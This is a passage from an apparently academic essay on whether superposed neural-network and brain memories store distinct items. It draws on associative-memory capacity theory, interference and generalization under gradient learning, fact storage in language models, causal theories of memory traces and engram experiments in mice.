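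With 1,000 dimensions and 100 items, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is √(99/1,000), or about 0.31. If the network keeps only the sign of each component, a component is wrong only when the crosstalk has the opposite sign to the signal and is larger than 1, which is about 3.2 standard deviations. This happens in roughly 0.07% of cases, so on average fewer than one of a retrieved vector's 1,000 components is wrong, and a little under half of the vectors are retrieved without error.

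| Items stored in 1,000 dimensions | Standard deviation of the crosstalk | Average wrong components out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 12 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 159 |

A better choice of cue can remove the crosstalk. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proved that exact retrieval is possible whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. He was studying activation patterns, but the same algebra applies to weights. Suppose k₁ is (1, 0) and k₂ is (0.6, 0.8). Presenting k₁ returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. Presenting (1, −0.75) returns v₁ alone, because this cue has a product of 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂. But constructing this cue requires knowing k₂ as well as k₁. In general, reading one item without error takes information about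 the keys of all the others.

Smolensky's method works for at most d items, because d dimensions have room for only d linearly independent keys. With more items, the weights and a complete list of the keys don't determine the values. For example, three keys of length 1 in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. Storing 1, 2 and 3 under these keys produces the same weights as storing 2, 3 and 4, because the extra 1 under each key cancels out. Fixing the keys was enough to divide the weights into items in the two-weight network, but when there are more items than dimensions, the values must also be restricted, for example to a fixed list of possible answers.

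### The limits of early associative memories

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the hologram as a model of memory. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, analyzed one of these, the Associative Net. Each weight is a switch that is either on or off. Each key and each value is a small set of active lines among many inactive ones. Storing a pair turns on every switch that joins an active key line to an active value line, and a switch that is already on stays on. To retrieve a value, the net activates the key's lines and selects the output lines whose switches to all of those key lines are on.

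Suppose a net with 1,000 input lines and 1,000 output lines stores pairs in which each key uses 10 input lines and each value uses 10 output lines. The net has a million switches, and each pair uses 100. After about 6,900 random pairs, half of the switches are on. An output line that doesn't belong to the value has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having all ten relevant switches on by accident, so each retrieval includes about one false line. At this point the net holds roughly half a bit of information per switch, and in very large nets this approaches 0.69 bits. Willshaw found that such efficiency is possible only for highly redundant messages, such as patterns with few active lines.

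The Associative Net combines its items without adding them, so a switch that is on doesn't show how many pairs turned it on. At the load just described, about half of the 100 switches that a pair uses also serve other pairs. Turning off all 100 to remove the pair would damage those other pairs. Turning off only the unshared switches would require a record of which pairs the net holds, and the switches don't contain one.

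*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which every unit can connect to every other, and each stored pattern is both key and value. The weights are a sum with one term for each pattern. The units update one another until their states stop changing, so a partial cue can recover a whole item. In Hopfield's example, such a memory should retrieve the full reference to a physics paper from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)".

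In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled 5 random patterns perfectly. With 15 patterns, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the others turned into quite different patterns. He concluded that a network can store about 0.15 patterns per unit before recall errors become severe.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that very large networks can store up to 0.138 patterns per unit. At this load, about 1.5% of the units in each retrieved pattern are wrong. Other researchers had proved that a network of N units keeps its patterns stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. This limit is lower because it allows no errors. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) adds a third limit, N/(4 ln N), for networks that must recall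 every pattern perfectly, not just most of them.

The learning rule affects capacity even more than the standard of accuracy does. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a network can store as many patterns as it has units if its learning rule accounts for correlations between patterns. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical upper bound of two patterns per unit. The table applies these formulas, which hold strictly only for very large networks, to a network of 1,000 units.

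| Learning rule and standard of accuracy | Random patterns in 1,000 units |
|---|---|
| Hebb's rule, about 1.5% errors | 138 |
| Hebb's rule, most patterns perfect | 72 |
| Hebb's rule, every pattern perfect | 36 |
| Rule that takes account of correlations | 1,000 |
| Theoretical upper bound | 2,000 |

Amit and colleagues found that a Hopfield network no longer has a solution resembling a stored pattern when it holds more than 0.138 patterns per unit. Above this limit, errors multiply because they become part of the network's next cue, whereas a matrix memory gets worse gradually. Hopfield had already noted that overloading makes all memories, old and new, irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget. One remedy is to cap the size of the weights, which preserves only recent patterns.

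This collapse shows that an item can pass the test of separable contribution and still not be retrievable. In a network of 1,000 units, a pattern adds the same term to the weights whether the network holds 100 patterns or 200, but the network can retrieve the pattern only in the first case. A separate term isn't necessary for retrieval either, since the Associative Net can retrieve items that don't have one.

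### Holographic memories and their lists

The product of two vectors with 1,000 components each is a grid of a million numbers, which is too large to serve as a key or value in the same memory. Plate's Holographic Reduced Representations, which Kanerva describes in *Fully Distributed Representation*, avoid this growth by using circular convolution. To combine vectors a and b, this operation computes each component of the result as

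cⱼ = the sum of aₖbⱼ₋ₖ over all k

with positions wrapping around from the start of the vector to the end. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) give (31, 31, 28). The result is no longer than the original vectors, and each of its components depends on every component of both. Several such results can be added together, and an approximate inverse of the operation then uses a key to recover a noisy copy of its value.

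Kanerva's own version uses random strings of 10,000 bits. The string that binds "name" to "Pat" has a 1 where their two strings differ and a 0 where they match. Applying the same operation to this string and "name" restores "Pat" exactly. A record for a 66-year-old man called Pat superposes three bindings, one each for name, sex and age, by giving each bit the value it has in at least two of the three.

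Applying "name" to this record produces a string that differs from "Pat" in about 25% of its bits, because a bit is wrong only when the other two bindings both differ from the right one at that position and so form the majority. Unrelated strings differ in about 50% of their bits, give or take half a percentage point, so there is little risk of confusion. Because the result is still only a noisy version of "Pat", the system needs a clean-up memory, a separate list of all valid strings, from which it picks the closest match.

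The list also determines what counts as an answer. The noisy string is as close to "Pat" as it is to two other strings, one combining "name", "sex" and "male" and the other combining "name", "age" and "66". Kanerva can treat these two as noise because they aren't in the clean-up memory, but nothing in the record itself identifies "Pat" as the stored item and the other two as by-products. Holographic records are usually activation patterns, but weights that superpose items raise the same problem.

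### Storing facts in a transformer

A language model also chooses its answers from a list, its vocabulary of tokens. This greatly increases the number of items a matrix can hold, because the right token only has to score higher than the others. A Hopfield network can store only about d patterns, but *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a d × d matrix used this way can store a number of associations roughly proportional to d², the number of weights.

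Barnfield and colleagues found the exact limit for random keys and answers. With n associations, the right answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer gets a random score with a standard deviation of √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. Setting this equal to 1 gives d² = 2n ln n, and Barnfield and colleagues proved that no matrix can do better when d is very large. For d = 1,000, which means a million weights, the formula gives about 46,000 associations, compared with about 100 vectors when nearly all of the 1,000 components had to be right. The limit is about 0.72 bits per weight.

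Adding up the associations falls slightly short of this limit because interference happens to be unusually strong for a few keys. Barnfield and colleagues therefore reserve a small share of the dimensions for corrections. Each correction is an extra term for one vulnerable item, and its size depends on how much the other items interfere. Near its limit, such a memory therefore still has terms for each item, but their size depends partly on what else the memory holds.

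Nichani and colleagues also studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. It receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and has to produce the answer. They proved that it can answer every question correctly if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, trained models could make up for having fewer weights of one kind by having more of the other.

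The two designs in the proof store a fact differently. In one, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP layer links this sum to "Paris". In the other, attention alone links "France" to every answer about France and "capital" to every capital. "Paris" gets the highest score because it is the only answer linked to both words. This second design has no single term for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, only one term linking "France" to "Paris" and another linking "capital" to "Paris". Even networks that are all associative memories can therefore store the same fact without sharing a distinctive term for it, which makes the test of common kind harder to pass.

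### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge language models can store by training them on controlled datasets of facts, such as the capital of the United States. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a fact with 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits. The models could store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

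Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random data, which contain no patterns to learn in place of the individual items. Models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters memorized more as the amount of data grew, until they reached capacity. With larger sets of ordinary text, the models began to generalize and memorized less of particular examples.

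Newer measurements vary more widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for one adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses the link between a model's size and its factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

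Part of the variation comes from what counts as storage. In the adapter experiments, a random sequence counted toward the total only if the model could encode it in fewer than 704 bits. For one model, the total on the largest dataset was zero, although training had shortened the code for unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had learned what random sequences look like in general, but the total excluded any sequence the adapter had only partly learned.

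These figures are all averages. At 2 bits per parameter, a 10-bit fact takes the capacity of five parameters, but this doesn't mean that a particular set of five parameters stores it. The fact that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters also doesn't show that facts share weights, because a filing cabinet's capacity grows in proportion to its size too.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction closer to the arithmetic of signal and crosstalk. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automated system to check the nearly 9,000 references against databases. Across 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within single families of models, the same two factors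 explained 74% to 94%.

A matrix memory would behave similarly. With Hebb's rule, presenting an item twice doubles its term in the weights and therefore its signal, and adding dimensions reduces crosstalk. But Smith and colleagues didn't measure signal or crosstalk inside any model. They use their account, which draws on feature superposition, to motivate their formula, not to derive it. They also accept that other accounts could fit the same data.

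### Counting items by their keys

Capacity theory is a good reply to Ramsey's doubt that superposed representations are intelligible. It defines them precisely, predicts their error rates, and shows how to add or remove one by adding or subtracting a single term. It also avoids a weakness of Network A, which may have learned a rule instead of 16 separate propositions, because no rule connects keys and values that are paired at random. Nichani and colleagues proved that a model needs at least N log₂ M bits to answer N questions about such pairs when each question has M possible answers. For 10,000 questions with 1,024 possible answers each, the minimum is 100,000 bits. If all the answers are correct, the weights must carry information about every one of them.

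Whoever counts the items in a matrix memory has to supply the keys. The memory produces an output for every cue, so a researcher gets a count of 100 only by trying the 100 keys used in training and checking the outputs against a list. A critic can therefore accept all of the mathematics and still hold that the items are distinct only in the list.

This objection is too strong for a lightly loaded memory. For any cue, the matrix outputs a weighted sum of the 100 stored values. Suppose we know only that every stored value consists of 1s and −1s. If the values are random and have 1,000 components, then almost certainly the only weighted sums of this form are the stored values and their exact opposites. The weights and this one general assumption about the values then determine which items are stored, except that the signs of an item's key and value could both be reversed.

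The method fails once there are more items than dimensions, as in the matrices that Barnfield and colleagues studied. The possible outputs then usually fill the whole space and include every vector of 1s and −1s, so the method can't distinguish the stored values from the rest. Even a network that imposes the right form on its outputs can produce some that were never stored. Hopfield stored 5 patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its opposite, but 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Amit and colleagues describe stable mixtures of several patterns, whose number grows at least exponentially with the number of patterns stored. Language models also produce references to papers that don't exist, and Smith and colleagues needed outside databases to tell which references were real.

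Master-keyed locks present the same difficulty. Each pin is cut in two places, one to fit the tenant's key and one to fit the caretaker's. With five pins, the lock opens for any of 32 combinations, although the locksmith made only two keys. Nobody could tell from the pins alone which two keys people carry. Both keys still open the lock, and a locksmith who knows them can alter the pins to exclude one.

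In a transformer, though, the model itself produces the keys, since its embeddings and earlier layers turn "the capital of France" into the vector that reaches a given weight matrix. Nichani and colleagues treat the embeddings as fixed and outside the associative memory, which can use them but not change them. A defender of distinct items can therefore argue that the network as a whole determines the keys, even if the matrix doesn't. But the earlier layers also turn a question about an invented country into a vector, and the matrix produces an output for that vector too. So although the earlier layers determine which key goes with each question, they don't determine which questions have stored answers.

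## Why shared storage produces both interference and generalization

Capacity theory counts the effect of one stored item on another as an error, but while a network is still learning, the same effect also produces correct answers to questions the network wasn't trained on.

### One quantity with two effects

Suppose each of two keys, k1 = (1, 0) and k2 = (0.6, 0.8), should retrieve the number 1. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap, k1·k2, is 0.6. Adding the keys gives the weights (1.6, 0.8), so each key retrieves 1.6, which is the intended 1 plus 0.6 of crosstalk from the other key.

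The delta rule does better because it corrects errors. If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1, presenting k1 changes the weights to (1, 0). The network then outputs 0.6 for k2 before any training on k2, so generalization has brought it more than halfway to the right answer. Presenting k2 corrects the remaining error of 0.4 but interferes with k1, raising its output by 0.4 × 0.6, to 1.24. If the trainer keeps alternating between the keys, each round leaves 36% of the previous round's error, and the weights approach (1, 0.5), which produce exactly 1 for both keys.

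Now suppose k2 should retrieve −1 instead. The network's first answer to k2 is still 0.6, so the error is −1.6, and correcting it lowers the answer to k1 by 0.96.

| Training | Answer to k1 | Answer to k2 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 with target 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| k1 with target 1, then k2 with target 1 | 1.24 | 1 |
| k1 with target 1, then k2 with target −1 | 0.04 | −1 |

In the last row, a single presentation of k2 reduces the output for k1 almost to zero. The network had room for both items, since the weights (1, −2) would give exactly 1 for k1 and −1 for k2.

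The same reasoning applies to larger networks. The gradient of an output is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output for input x, and let e(x) be the error, the target minus the output. A small training step on x changes the weights by η·e(x)·g(x), where η is the learning rate. The output for another input, y, therefore changes by about

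η · e(x) · [g(x)·g(y)]

The part in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. In the two-weight network, the gradient is the input, so the formula is exact and the inner product is the overlap between the keys. The change counts as generalization if it suits y and as interference if it doesn't.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) includes the targets in the quantity itself by using gradients of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It calls a positive inner product transfer and a negative one interference. This version misses interference when the network already answers y perfectly, because the loss gradient for y is then zero, and so is the inner product. Training on x can still ruin the answer to y, as in the last row of the table.

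Both versions describe one small step, but in a network with hidden units, the gradients change as the weights do. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on one task and then a second, which ranged from cooperative to contradictory, forgot most when the second task required opposite outputs for the same inputs. This made the gradients point in opposite directions. The networks forgot much less when the second task was a compromise between the two extremes. The paper still treats gradient overlap as "a local diagnostic of task conflict" and not as a complete theory of forgetting.

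### Catastrophic interference

Early researchers knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but they often described the effect as mild. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that it could be severe, in an experiment recounted in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). A network learned 17 sums that involve adding 1, and then trained only on 17 sums that involve adding 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

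People forget more gradually. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the old pairs slowly as they learned the new ones. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it again forgot catastrophically.

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributed catastrophic forgetting to overlap between hidden-layer activation patterns. French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller activation at each hidden unit and averaging the results. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.3. In the gradient account, this overlap matters because the gradient for the weights into an output unit is proportional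 to the hidden activations, so two inputs that strongly activate the same hidden units can have gradients with a large inner product. But French's measure ignores the targets, so it can't show whether the overlap will help or harm.

French tested his explanation by reducing the overlap. During training, he slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered that of the others, so that each input came to rely on only a few units. His network had eight hidden units and learned eleven associations, then a twelfth. After that, it did very badly on an old association. A network trained without the adjustment needed 330 training cycles on average to relearn that association. Relearning took 81 cycles when French raised the activation of one unit for each input, and 53 when he raised two. With four, the benefit almost disappeared.

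He concluded that a trade-off between forgetting and generalization is inevitable. A lookup table avoids forgetting but can't generalize. Riemer and colleagues similarly argue that sharing weights increases the potential for both transfer and interference. The conclusion is too strong if it means that overlap always does damage. French's later review describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain. When the networks then learned new items from that domain, catastrophic interference disappeared. In the formula, the gradients may still overlap, but e(x) is small because the network already answers the new items almost correctly.

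### Inference about new members of a category

Rogers and McClelland based a theory of human knowledge on the helpful side of this effect, generalization. They argue that people learn about the world through gradual changes to shared connection weights. Much of their work uses a small network, designed by David Rumelhart, that learns facts about eight living things, including a robin, a canary, a salmon and an oak. Given a thing and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", the network outputs every correct completion, here "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

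Rumelhart added a new input unit for "sparrow" and trained the network only on the facts that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. He let only the weights leading out of the new unit change. Given "sparrow" as input, the network then also activated the outputs for grow, move and fly, and for skin, wings and feathers. Its outputs were intermediate for properties that only some birds have. The sparrow unit now produced a hidden pattern similar to those for the robin and the canary, so the existing weights gave similar outputs.

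Learning about penguins has the opposite effect, because they are birds but can't fly. When the same network trained repeatedly on only what penguins can do, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly and its answers about other birds got much worse, so the same training produced both generalization and interference. When training mixed the penguin facts with all the old ones, the network learned the new facts more slowly but with very little interference.

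### Two memory systems

Mixing old and new material limits interference, but people often remember something after a single experience, without reviewing everything else they know. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain solves this problem with two complementary systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly. Its patterns have few active neurons and therefore overlap little, which limits interference. The neocortex changes slowly, learning the new material bit by bit as the hippocampus reactivates it, in between continued exposure to older material. This gradual learning lets the neocortex find what many experiences have in common.

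Engineers use a similar remedy called experience replay, in which a program keeps some earlier examples and mixes them into later training. Riemer and colleagues combined replay with a method that encourages the gradients of different examples to point in similar directions, so that future learning is more likely to help than to harm.

French's review describes an experiment with rats that suggests the order of learning matters in animals too. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, as if nothing remained of the original lesson. Rats that had learned both durations in the same period could later switch between them quickly.

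The original theory implied that the neocortex should always learn slowly. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, revised it to allow rapid learning of information that fits existing knowledge. The formula would predict this, because such information requires only small corrections that tend to agree with older knowledge.

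### Facts written one after another into a language model

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied interference between individual facts. They taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, twenty invented facts. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of extra weights and merged it into the model before starting the next.

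One experiment compared two ways of training models on a series of twenty facts. The first repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats, and the second used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on all twenty, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the results were 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

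Accuracy on an earlier fact depended mainly on how the model learned the *later* facts. In another experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. When it learned the later ten from repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact was 9.0% if the model had learned that fact from repeated statements and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When it learned the later ten from varied examples, accuracy on the first fact was 47.8% and 44.2%, respectively.

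O'Neill and colleagues also looked for traces of facts that the model had apparently forgotten. They measured the log-probability of a standard statement of each fact, a score for how likely the model is to produce that wording. They rescaled the score so that 0 was its value for the original model and 1 was its value immediately after the model learned the fact. At the end of the sequence, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, but the median score in those cases was 0.69, meaning that about 69% of the original gain remained.

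Of the model's 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues describe this as the newest fact, but their detailed count covers any later one. The model seems to have generalized later facts to questions about earlier ones, which would make the interference a kind of misplaced generalization. Repeated statements may encourage this by training the model to answer almost any question with the same sentence.

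Several conditions limit what the 69% shows:

- All 54 cases come from training on repeated statements. With varied examples, only three cases met the same standard of failure.
- The grading was strict. An answer that stated the fact but didn't answer the question counted as wrong, so the model may still have been able to state some of the "forgotten" facts.
- The study reports no scores for similar statements that the model never learned. Training on twenty short, strange claims might raise the probability of any such claim, including one about an imaginary metal that was never in the training data.
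- Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more overall, so the size of the changes may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

The model also got worse at unrelated tasks. Its average score on a set of them fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, even with varied examples.

Reducing the measured overlap between weight changes may not reduce interference between facts. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that made successive sets of extra weights respond to more nearly perpendicular inputs. The penalty reduced the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 but didn't clearly improve accuracy on earlier facts, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. This result doesn't refute the gradient account, because the overlap was already tiny and the penalty didn't control how the changes would combine in later layers.

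Other researchers have found similar signs that seemingly lost abilities remain stored. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues, who found that such abilities could return when a prompt looked less like the new training data. Sun and colleagues restored performance with partial explanations and even with meaningless additions to the prompt.

### Whether interference counts for or against separate items

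McCloskey and Cohen's network supports the claim that stored items are not separate, if "separate" means stored in separate locations. When learning one sum destroys another, at least one weight that changed during the new learning must also have helped to produce the old answer.

But items can interfere with each other and still pass the test of selective change. With the weights (1, 0.5), both keys retrieve 1. Changing only the second weight, to −2, makes k2 retrieve −1 and leaves the answer to k1 unchanged. The delta rule causes interference because it changes the weights in the direction of k2 instead of changing only the second weight. Interference therefore depends on how a network learns as well as on how it stores items.

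The test of separable contribution is harder to pass when keys overlap. The delta rule reaches the weights (1, 0.5) by adding, in total, 0.625·k1 and 0.625·k2. If the first item's contribution is what its own training added, it is (0.625, 0). Subtracting this lowers the answer to k1 only to 0.375 and also lowers the answer to k2 to 0.625. To reduce the answer to k1 to zero without changing the answer to k2, one must subtract (1, −0.75). So even after the keys are fixed, the first item's share of the weights could reasonably be either what its training added or what must be subtracted to remove it without changing the answer to k2. The two are equal when the keys are at right angles.

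Two distinct demands on the weights are enough to produce interference, even if the items aren't stored separately. This answers defenders of separate items, who can argue that interference takes at least two things, so items that interfere must be distinct. Training on k2 also changes the network's answers to cues that nobody has ever used, and by the same formula. Similarly, tightening a guitar's neck can correct one string's pitch and spoil another's, although the neck has no separate state for each note.

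A trace that survives failed recall is better evidence, because it shows that the answer can disappear before the information does. In the two-weight network, the answer to k1 is only 0.04 after k2 has learned −1. But the cue (1, −0.75), which Smolensky's method gives for reading the first item without crosstalk, still retrieves exactly 1, because training on k2 couldn't affect it. The first item looked lost only because the trainer used a cue that was sensitive to the second. However, only one component of the shared weight vector survives, and it doesn't reveal what the trainer stored.

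Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for traces of forgotten material by measuring how quickly a network relearned it. Relearning was often very fast, though French's review notes that later work found deeper forgetting too. Fast relearning alone doesn't settle whether the contents were individually encoded, because the surviving trace might be a general readiness to learn material of that kind.

The case for distinct items would be stronger if the gain in log-probability were specific to what the model had learned. The statement that Zorvathine melts when cooled should keep a larger gain than either an equally strange statement about another invented metal or a false variant about Zorvathine. The case would be stronger still if a prompt or a little retraining could bring back that fact while other forgotten facts stayed forgotten.

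If statements the model never learned gained just as much, the 69% would reflect a general change in the model rather than a trace of each fact. Skeptics would also gain support if no method could revive one forgotten fact without reviving or disturbing others. Some evidence already suggests such links. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which a model's performance on a forgotten document recovered while the model trained on other documents, before it saw the forgotten one again.

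## Overlapping memory traces in brains

Philosophers of memory ask a similar question about human experiences. Someone who remembers a dinner from last spring has usually been to many similar dinners, and something must link the memory to that particular one. The most influential account of this link is the causal theory that C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published in 1966. It requires each remembered event to leave a lasting trace, and it isn't obvious that a brain with superposed memories would contain such traces.

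### A trace for each event

Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* sets out Martin and Deutscher's conditions for remembering an event. People must have observed the event and must now represent it with reasonable accuracy. Their experience of it must also have produced a lasting state in them, the memory trace, which helps cause the later representation. Martin and Deutscher added that the trace must share the event's structure, but most later philosophers think only science can settle what traces are like.

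One of their examples shows why the theory needs a trace. Kent tells his friend Gray about an accident he was in. A second accident then destroys Kent's memory of that period, and Gray tells him the details. Kent later forgets this conversation but retains the details. A causal chain connects the first accident to what Kent now believes, but it runs through Gray. Álvarez, in *Remembering and relearning*, notes that philosophers generally judge that Kent has relearned the facts and doesn't remember the accident. According to the causal theory, he lacks a surviving trace produced by the first accident.

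Langland-Hassan calls traces of this kind monogamous, because each comes from one event and enables a person to remember only that event. The alternative is a promiscuous trace, which is shaped by several events and can help a person remember any of them. He compares promiscuous traces to a stage kitchen that a theater company reuses for every kitchen scene.

### Sutton's superposed traces and Robins's objection

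The philosopher John Sutton argued in *Philosophy and Memory Traces* (2007; first published 1998) that memories are stored only in superposition, and that people reconstruct them instead of reproducing them. He compared this view with an older theory in which memories were patterns in "animal spirits", fluids that moved through pores in the brain. In both theories, memory does not work like an archive, and memories can interfere with one another. Many memory scientists regard this interference as a point in favor of such theories, because people do confuse the details of similar events.

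Sarah Robins argued in 2016 that a causal theorist can't accept traces of this kind. Suppose a woman often drinks wine at parties, and each party strengthens her association between the two. She may correctly recall that there was wine at last month's party, but her recall reflects all those parties, and nothing in it singles out last month's. Álvarez quotes her as saying that what people reconstruct from such traces reflects many events, "including possibly cases of relearning." A superposed trace can therefore have the right content for a memory of the party without a causal history linking it to that party in particular.

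Sutton and O'Brien (2023), in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, reply that traces can be distributed, have content and still fit the causal theory. They propose that remembering requires a causal connection between the experience and the recall, but not necessarily a unique and distinguishable one. They also require the content of the recall to be suitably related to that of the experience. O'Brien also developed, with Opie, the account on which connection weights represent things by resembling them.

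The two sides largely agree about what superposed storage would be like, but they disagree about whether remembering an event requires a causal path that belongs to that event alone. Robins holds that the causal theory depends on this premise, which Sutton and O'Brien reject.

A simple calculation gives Sutton and O'Brien some support. Suppose the two-weight network is trained on the same item twice, and each time Hebb's rule adds 1·k1 to its weights. The network now outputs 2, but would have output 1 if either occasion had not happened. Each occasion had a definite effect, although nobody could read its share from the total. So an event may have influenced the weights even if its influence can't be detected.

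The delta rule gives a different result. If the target is 2 and the learning rate is 1, the first occasion brings the answer to 2, and the second changes nothing because there is no error left to correct. If brains learned only this way, a person might describe a second, identical party perfectly without the description depending on that party. This would not count as remembering the second party, even by Sutton and O'Brien's weaker standard.

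Álvarez thinks supporters of distributed traces face a dilemma. If they accept promiscuous traces, they can't exclude relearning, but if they require each trace to come from one event, they give up the distinctive part of their view. He considers a compromise in which the trace must come at least *partly* from the remembered event, but rejects it because it still requires each event to have a distinct influence. I think he rejects this too quickly, because the level of a lake can depend partly on last Tuesday's rain even if nobody can pick out the water that fell that day.

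Langland-Hassan offers another solution, which accepts promiscuous traces but uses something else to connect the recall to the event, such as a belief formed at the time. Álvarez objects that someone like Kent could lose the trace but keep the belief, so the belief wouldn't distinguish remembering from relearning. The proposal also needs the belief itself to last as a distinct state, so the problem of separate storage arises again for beliefs.

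Kent's story also assumes that an injury can remove everything one period left in his memory while the rest still works. Whether such selective change is possible in brains is a question for experiments.

### Tagging and reactivating cells

Neuroscientists call a physical memory trace an engram. Some philosophers doubt that engrams are superposed in the way Sutton describes. In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski treats them as discrete structures, each formed by an individual experience and containing a stable index in the hippocampus.

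Researchers can find the cells involved in a memory because recently active neurons switch on a gene called c-fos. They alter mice so that neurons that switch on this gene also produce a light-sensitive protein. Doxycycline, a drug given in the mice's food, blocks production of the protein. The researchers withdraw the drug before training and restore it afterwards, which tags mainly the cells that were active during training. Later, they can use light from an optical fiber to make the tagged cells fire or, with a different protein, to silence them.

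*Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes two experiments with this method. Liu and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice learned to associate a place with a shock. Later, shining light on these cells was enough to make the mice freeze in fear. Ramirez and colleagues tagged cells that were active in a harmless place, then reactivated them while the mice received a shock somewhere else. The mice came to fear the harmless place.

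Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) write in a review of this research that neuroscientists can now identify and manipulate "discrete memories". But these experiments show only that activating certain cells is enough to produce a certain response. The same cells might also help store other memories, as every weight in a superposed network does.

Other studies have found that memories share cells. According to *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, when animals form two associations within a few hours, overlapping groups of neurons encode them in both the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region important for fear. If researchers silence the shared cells, one memory no longer triggers the other, but each remains intact. The shared cells therefore seem to link the memories, while each memory's other cells are enough to recall it. In van Gelder's terms, the memories are only partly superposed.

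### Removing one of two overlapping memories

Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, tested whether they could remove one of two memories that share cells. Mice heard a 7 kHz tone for 30 seconds, with a mild shock during the last two seconds. Five hours later, the mice had the same training with a 2 kHz tone. The researchers measured memory by the animals' freezing in response to a tone. In a separate check with two groups of 11 mice, the animals could tell the tones apart.

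JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the work, explains that the two memories shared neurons in the lateral amygdala but used different neurons in the auditory cortex, which sends signals to the amygdala. The researchers could therefore try to change the connections carrying one tone's signals without changing those carrying the other's.

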